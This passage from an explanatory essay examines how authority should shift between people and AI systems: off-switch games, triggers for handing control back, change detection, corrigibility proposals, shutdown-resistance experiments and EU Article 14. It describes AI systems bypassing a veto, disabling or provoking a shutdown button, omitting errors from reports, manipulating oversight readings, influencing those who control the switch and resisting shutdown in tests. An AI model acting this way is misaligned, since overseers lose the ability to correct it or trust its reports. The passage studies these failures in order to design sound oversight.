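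A program with a missing feature has the most reason to dismiss the owner's correction when that correction is most valuable. In the bakery example, the owner reads the notice on the office door and orders 60 loaves. A program that cannot represent the closure can explain the order only as a mistake, so it might bake 100 anyway.

Milli and colleagues tested a partial remedy. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether its model can explain each one separately. If the model can't explain many of them, it is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. Robots whose models lacked features did better with this check than without it, and robots with complete models lost nothing in the long run. The check measures how well the machine understands the people who direct it, which is closer to what the scaling rule needs than a measure of volatility. But the robot ran the check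 only once, at the start. A program that had passed it years earlier would have to repeat it to notice that the offices had closed.

For now, they recommend that robots "err on the side of obedience". That is a reason for a fixed rule with a strong human veto, at least until designers can trust a machine's model of what people want.

### When the machine also has private information

The original game gives the person all the relevant knowledge. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, let each side see something that the other can't. In one of their examples, an assistant has a program that deletes files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the program was written for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely:

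| Value of running the program | Written for 1.0 | Written for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. They do better if the assistant runs the old program without asking and asks only about the new one. The average then rises to 1.75, because the person can tell from being asked that the program is the new one. Even a perfectly helpful assistant working with a perfectly rational person can therefore have a reason to bypass the veto.

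Garber and colleagues also proved that if one side knows everything relevant that the other knows, it can safely make all the decisions. The difficult cases are those in which each side knows something relevant that the other doesn't. In these cases, giving the person more information can make the best assistant ask less often, even though it improves the average result. Letting the two exchange a limited number of messages can do the same. But if the assistant can pass on everything it has seen, it can always leave the decision to the person.

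Turbulence may make it harder for a human to have the same information as the machine. A power grid's computers collect more measurements during a disturbance than on a quiet day, and the operators have less time to read them. Better displays and summaries could therefore matter as much as formal authority, since a veto is more valuable when the person using it has that information.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) studies what a person should infer when a machine asks a question. A warehouse robot is about to pull an item from a high shelf, and its sensors have detected that the shelf will collapse. The operator, who lacks this data, thinks there is a 30% chance of danger. Her payoff is 430 for a safe retrieval and −840 for a dangerous one, so she expects to gain 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would let the robot proceed. The robot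 expects that asking would reduce the payoff by 100 without changing the outcome, so it doesn't ask, and the load falls.

The operator would refuse the robot's request if she thought the chance of danger was above 34%. General turbulence could push her estimate past that point, which would give the robot a reason to ask. This is how the scaling rule is meant to work. But if both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has detected danger, she stops it whenever it asks, whatever she believed beforehand, so asking also works in calm conditions, when she isn't expecting trouble.

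A request for approval has to be rare enough for people to treat it as a warning. Claude Code's users saw such requests constantly, so they had little reason to treat another one that way. A machine that asked about everything in volatile conditions could make its most important question look routine, even if it had more reason to ask than before.

In Tong's model, the person can intervene only after the machine asks. The model therefore describes how to share decisions, but not the right to stop a machine that never asks.

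### Machines that don't value the answer

The argument for deference also assumes that the machine will choose to learn what the person thinks. Neth gives two reasons why it might not. A machine may follow a decision rule that gives extra weight to the worst case, which can favour avoiding information that might be misleading. A machine may also assign some probability to processing the answer incorrectly, because updating beliefs exactly is too hard to compute in complex problems. In either case, it can sometimes be rational to turn down free information. Designers might choose a cautious decision rule for dangerous conditions without realising that it weakens the machine's reason to defer.

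Neth's other objection is that the machine may misunderstand the answer. When Rob thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90, asking gains only 0.5, so a 1.3% chance of mixing up yes and no makes it better to book without asking. When the range is −40 to 60, asking is still better up to about a 30% chance of a mix-up. Uncertainty makes asking worthwhile at a higher risk of misunderstanding, just as it does at a higher risk of human error.

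A machine's design also affects whether it defers to a human. Benavoli and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases in which a machine learned a person's tastes from 30 noisy choices. A version that kept only its best estimate of those tastes never deferred, while versions that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did, even when they calculated it only roughly.

*The Oversight Game* (2025) replaces uncertainty with training. Over many steps, the AI learns from rewards when to act and when to ask. The original game is a special case of this one. This setup is closer to how developers train current systems than a machine that calculates the value of *U*. But what an AI learns under one set of conditions may not carry over to another, so a regime shift could weaken its habit of asking along with everything else it learned.

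For an AI whose goals are settled, a human veto is only a risk to those goals. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that such an agent has an incentive to make a veto less likely, even if its goal is human welfare. It could do so without harming anyone, for example by making itself indispensable or by influencing the few people who control the switch. Clark accepts that the incentive reverses for an agent that is uncertain about its goals and faces reasonably rational people. He also accepts that researchers disagree about how common settled goals are in practice. If agents with settled goals exist, volatility could make the veto more valuable to people without giving those agents any more reason to respect it.

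*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes the person's wish to shut the machine down an explicit input to the game, separate from their opinion of the proposed action. Alice could therefore stop Rob even if she thought the hotel was a good choice. The aim is a machine that people can safely switch off, that doesn't block the switch or try to get people to press it, and that otherwise does its job well.

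## The trigger: detecting a change and deciding who declares it

In the off-switch game, the machine decides when to consult a person. Under the scaling rule, authority shifts when conditions change, so someone has to decide how to measure those conditions and how much they must change before people take over. The trigger can be an event, a measurement or a person's declaration.

### Events, measurements and declarations

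Inagaki describes a critical-event trigger as one that shifts control when an event on a prepared list occurs. General Electric's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor has one that follows the scaling rule. O'Hara and Higgins write that a computer can run normal operations such as start-up, but it returns control to the operators if it detects an abnormal condition or a major change, such as an emergency shutdown of the reactor.

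Events are the simplest triggers to build, but they miss anything that nobody thought to list. An event can also shift just part of a task to the machine. Aegis, a US Navy combat system, has a mode in which it prepares a weapon automatically but a person must press the fire button. In another mode it defends the ship by itself, because a person might be too slow.

A measurement-based trigger tracks a quantity continuously. Most research has measured the operator, through workload, heart rate or pupil size, so that a machine could help an overloaded operator. Inagaki notes that operators may dislike being monitored, that sensors can react to momentary fluctuations, and that poor performance shows up only after help was needed. A scaling rule would instead measure the environment or the machine's errors, but a rise in errors also shows up late. Some designs therefore look for an early sign.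 In an experiment by Kaber and Riley, people got help with their main task when they began to do worse at a secondary one.

A person can also declare that conditions have changed. In Inagaki's example, pilots have programmed an automatic landing when a controller radios that strong winds have forced a change of runway. The autopilot has no data on this change. The new runway lacks the equipment for automatic landings, so the pilots have to fly the approach by hand over mountains.

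O'Hara and Higgins note that declaring a change takes effort when operators are busiest, and that operators sometimes don't bother. An automatic trigger spares them the effort but can disorient them. O'Hara and Higgins cite researchers who favour combining several kinds of trigger, so that the failure of one matters less. Under the scaling rule, either a measurement or a person could start a handover, so one could still happen if an alarm failed, as FirstEnergy's did.

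### How long a change takes to detect

Measurements vary by chance, so a trigger that reacts quickly will also give false alarms. The cumulative-sum test, which statisticians developed in the 1950s for factory quality control, makes this tradeoff precise. After each observation, the test adds a score to a running total. The score is positive if the observation fits the changed conditions better than the old ones, and negative if it fits them worse. The total never goes below zero, and the test raises an alarm when the total passes a set limit.

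Suppose the test is looking for a rise of one standard deviation in the average. The score for each observation is its distance above the old average, in standard deviations, minus 0.5. Before the change, the score averages −0.5, so the total stays near zero. Afterwards it averages +0.5, and the total climbs. A limit of 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000, keeps false alarms to at most about one per 1,000 observations. At 0.5 per observation, the total takes about 14 observations to reach it. In general,

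average delay ≈ ln(average number of observations between false alarms) / information per observation

The information per observation is the average score after the change. It is 0.5 for this shift in the average and about 0.81 if the standard deviation doubles while the average stays the same, so the test detects the doubling after about nine observations. How long that takes depends on how often someone measures:

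| Readings | Average rises by one standard deviation | Standard deviation doubles | False alarms, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market, every second | 14 seconds | 9 seconds | One per 17 minutes |
| Hospital, every day | 2 weeks | 9 days | One per 2.7 years |
| Hospital, every week | 14 weeks | 9 weeks | One per 19 years |

A false alarm every 17 minutes could halt a stock exchange 23 times a day. If the exchange will accept only one a year, it has to raise the limit from 6.9 to 15.6, which lengthens the delays to 31 and 19 seconds. Cutting false alarms by a factor of almost 6,000 therefore slightly more than doubles the delay. But programs can trade tens of thousands of contracts in 31 seconds, as they did in the flash crash.

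The University of Michigan's committee stopped its sepsis model three to four weeks after the first COVID-19 patient arrived. A test on daily figures would probably have detected a shift of one standard deviation sooner, and a test on weekly figures much later. Halving the shift cuts the information per observation to a quarter, so detecting a shift of half a standard deviation takes about 55 daily readings, or eight weeks.

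Volatility can also trigger a false alarm in a test for a regime shift. If the standard deviation doubles and the average stays the same, the test for a higher average gives a false alarm about every 50 observations. A designer who wants to give people control only after a regime shift therefore has to track the standard deviation as well and adjust the scores for it. These calculations assume that observations are independent and follow a bell curve. Large price moves and infections tend to come in clusters, so real tests need higher limits and take longer to detect a shift.

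### Separate thresholds for taking and returning control

A trigger with a single threshold can pass control back and forth between people and the machine, which engineers call flapping. Suppose people take over whenever a volatility index is above 30, and successive readings are 29, 31, 28, 32, 27, 31, 24 and 19. Control changes hands six times. If the machine instead resumes only when the index falls below 20, control changes hands twice.

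O'Hara and Higgins warn that a measurement drifting around one threshold could make the automation switch modes every few seconds. They also cite research in which pilots and other operators often did not notice that an automated system had changed mode, so each unnecessary switch is another chance for the operator to misunderstand who is in charge. A minimum time between switches helps, provided that it doesn't delay an urgent takeover.

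A wide gap between the thresholds may keep people in control long after their involvement has stopped helping. If they take over when the index rises above 30 and hand back control when it falls below 20, an index that settled at 25 would leave them in charge indefinitely. Someone would then have to decide whether 25 was the new normal and whether the machine could handle it. Testing the machine under the new conditions is a better way to find out than relying on the index.

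### When the AI can influence the reading

So far we have assumed that the AI does not manipulate the volatility reading. But an AI often produces the data people use to judge it, or acts on the thing they measure. If human authority falls whenever the reading is low, the AI can gain control by lowering the reading.

An agent could learn to leave errors out of its reports without planning to escape control. Suppose developers reward it for finished tasks, and it finishes ten an hour alone but six when people make more of the decisions. If omitting minor errors from its status reports keeps people away but reduces its output by one task an hour, it still finishes nine. Training that rewards finished tasks would then reinforce the omissions, even if nobody intended them.

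A calm reading can also be wrong by accident. When people check fewer decisions, they find fewer errors, so an index that counts those errors falls. Suppose people check half of an agent's 1,000 decisions and find ten errors, and a rule based on the index then cuts checking to a tenth of decisions. The agent's error rate triples, but people find only six errors in the next 1,000 decisions. The index has fallen by 40% while the actual number of errors has risen from 20 to 60. A rule that uses errors to set human authority should at least divide them by the number of decisions checked, and those decisions should be chosen at random.

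Designers can avoid much of this problem by measuring something the AI doesn't affect. For the dam, upstream rainfall is a better trigger than the water level, because the program affects the level by controlling the gates. Similarly, a large trading program affects the price of whatever it trades. When an AI agent's own errors are the main source of turbulence, there may be no independent measure, so the developer needs a separate monitor whose records the agent can't edit.

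### What corrigibility requires

Researchers have studied this incentive mostly for a shutdown button. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, introduced the term for an AI that tolerates or assists correction, doesn't deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves people's ability to correct it as it changes. For the button, they set out five requirements:

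1. The AI shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the button from being pressed.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or cause someone else to.
4. Any new systems it builds also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Requirements 2 and 3 conflict. Suppose the AI's task is worth 10 to it, shutdown is worth 2, and people will press the button with probability one half. Leaving the button alone is worth 6 on average. If disabling the button subtracts 1 from the value of the task, the AI gets 9 by disabling it. Raising the value of shutdown to 20 removes that incentive but gives the AI a reason to provoke people into pressing the button, perhaps by doing something dangerous.

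Utility indifference, a technique Armstrong proposed, tries to make shutdown worth exactly as much to the AI, on average, as carrying on would have been. It does this by giving the AI a correction if someone presses the button. In the example, the correction makes shutdown worth 10. Disabling the button would leave the AI with 9, so it has no reason to do that, or to give up any value to provoke a shutdown. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an online reference article, adds that the AI should want to keep the switch working even if it can modify itself.

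Soares and colleagues proved that their version of the technique fails this last test. For example, an AI that writes software for construction machinery would make no sacrifice, however small, to ensure that the machines obey a shutdown command. The correction compensates the AI for shutdown, so it gains nothing by making sure that shutdown works.

The technique can also lead an AI to "manage the news". Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the AI if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so letting the toss play out is worth 5 on average. The AI could build a device that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The correction makes shutdown worth as much as the AI expects to get when the button isn't pressed. With the device in place, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so shutdown is also worth 10. The plan is therefore worth 10 instead of 5, and the AI arranges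 to be shut down whenever the coin lands tails.

A similar flaw could affect the scaling rule even without this technique. Suppose 20 of a trading program's 100 sessions will end badly, and the program can trigger a handover just before each one does. It then has a perfect record in the 80 sessions it completes, while the losses in the other 20 happen under human control. A company that relaxed controls because of this record would be rewarding the program for handing over sessions that were about to end badly.

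### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

A newer method starts by giving the AI an easy way to refuse correction. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of an agent that has to cross a tile where it may receive a shutdown request, near a button that blocks such requests. If the agent is allowed to refuse requests, it goes straight to its target and refuses any it receives, but if its developers forbid refusal, it makes a detour to press the button.

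Hudson's method first lets the agent refuse requests at no cost, so it gains nothing from the detour. It then rewards each action with the value the agent predicts for that action if it refused all requests, plus a small bonus for accepting them. If going straight there is worth 10 and the detour is worth 9, going straight there and accepting earns 10.1, so the agent does that. The agent receives the reward when it chooses the action, before any shutdown, so it has no later reward to protect. The method produced the intended behaviour in simple grid worlds. With language models, a version written into the prompt greatly reduced how often they disguised their reasoning to avoid a monitor that could have them shut down.

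The method leaves a gap that matters for a trigger, because it discourages only actions that have some downside for the agent. Hudson therefore notes that disrupting the channel for corrections must have at least a slight downside. Changing a number in a status report has almost none for an AI, so a reading that the AI writes itself is a poor channel for correction, even if the AI has Hudson's kind of goal.

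*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks an AI's goals so that it considers its ordinary task only after satisfying the safety goals above it. No amount of success at the task can then make up for interfering with shutdown. *The Oversight Game* attributes this approach to Nayebi and notes that, unlike the off-switch game, it doesn't require the AI to be uncertain about what people want. Nayebi's paper proves the result exactly for a single step. It also shows that corrigibility and benefit to people are logically independent, since an AI can obey every correction and still produce bad results.

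One of the ranked goals requires the AI's actions to leave the predicted chance of a successful shutdown unchanged. This is reasonable for a button, which has nothing to do with the AI's work, but much harder to apply to a volatility trigger. A good dam program makes the water level steadier, which lowers the chance that a trigger based on that level will call the operator. The program could not do its job without affecting the trigger, but if it is allowed to affect the trigger, it could do so for the wrong reasons. An override that depends on volatility can satisfy requirements 2 and 3 only if the AI cannot influence the reading.

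Thornley proposes an AI with no preference between longer and shorter runs of activity, so that it has no reason to avoid shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this makes the AI less useful. In one example, an agent in a simple game can press a button that extends the game from two steps to five and lets it collect more coins. An ordinary agent presses the button, but one trained on Thornley's principle chooses at random between the short and long games, however many coins the long one offers.

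Thorstad also offers the best defence of a conditional override. He defines the shutdown problem relative to particular circumstances, because an AI need not respond to every request in the same way. He argues that an AI that would rather keep working may stop once people ask, because the request is evidence that continuing would do harm. He is concerned with circumstances in which continuing would lead to an existential catastrophe, which are far more extreme than a volatile market or a flood.

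He is also sceptical of the experimental evidence that AI resists shutdown. Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Unclear instructions may therefore explain much of the resistance, and the task involved no serious harm. But clear instructions don't help if the AI also decides whether the circumstances call for obedience, so someone else has to make that judgement.

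Clark regards designing an AI that stays indifferent to correction as an unsolved problem. He notes that Orseau and Armstrong showed how to keep repeated interruptions from distorting some learning algorithms. Their guarantee covers particular algorithms and holds only in the long run, so it gives little assurance about an agent that people interrupt mainly during rare periods of turbulence.

### Keeping the right to stop fixed

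If people could stop an AI only when a reading was high, the rule would fail the first of the five requirements whenever conditions looked calm. The obvious fix is to scale only the share of decisions and leave the right to stop the AI unchanged. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* takes this approach for AI agents. People should be able to pause, redirect or stop an agent at any point, through controls outside its reasoning that it can't tamper with. Organisations that use agents set their own thresholds for intervening, in proportion to how serious an anomaly is, and can slow or isolate an agent before shutting it down.

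This limits what an AI can gain from a false report of calm. The AI would make more of the routine decisions, but people could still stop it if they knew they should. However, someone who makes few decisions and sees a calm reading has little reason to look further.

Inagaki, Furukawa and Itoh (2005), in *Human Interaction with Adaptive Automation*, measured how relying on a trigger affects people's readiness. Twenty students used a driving simulator with automatic cruise control, which could not brake hard enough if the car ahead slowed suddenly. They took an average of 1.62 seconds to brake with no alert system and 1.29 seconds after a series of correct alerts. When the system then missed an emergency, the average rose to 2.63 seconds, about a second longer than with no alert system.

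Half the students had a second missed alert immediately afterwards and braked in 1.73 seconds, so the first had made them more careful. But their trust in the alerts soon recovered, and the researchers concluded that drivers need a technical backup. The experiment was small. It also involved less than an hour of driving, and an operator whose trigger has worked for years may react even more slowly.

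A stop mechanism can also break without anyone noticing. Suppose each month's software changes have a 1% chance of breaking it. If staff test it once a year, there is about an 11% chance that it is broken by the time of the test. With monthly tests, the chance is about 1%. Staff also need to review some of the AI's decisions in calm periods, because testing the mechanism doesn't give them practice at judging those decisions. If they check a random 100 of its 5,000 decisions and its error rate has risen from 1% to 5%, they should find about five errors instead of one, whatever the AI reports.

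### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law makes a similar distinction for high-risk AI. The European Commission's *Article 14*, in the text consolidated in July 2026, requires human oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The people overseeing the system must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

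The first part allows the amount of oversight to vary but doesn't require it to change from hour to hour. Volatility could count as part of the context of use, but a company could also comply by choosing a suitable fixed level of oversight in advance. The requirement for a means of stopping the system is closer to a fixed rule, although the article requires these powers only "as appropriate and proportionate". The requirement for a safe state is hard to meet for systems such as the dam, which have no safe way to wait.

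Article 14 also addresses some of the human weaknesses that undermine a right to stop the system. Operators must be able to detect anomalies and stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some uses in policing, migration and border control. This requirement is the same in quiet and busy periods.

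None of these requirements applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Most systems already on the market by then will have to comply only if their designs change significantly afterwards, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A regime shift can make a system unreliable without changing its design, so the shift alone would not trigger the requirement. A hiring program sold in November 2027 could therefore stay outside Article 14 for years, even if the job market changed so much that the program's old data no longer described it.
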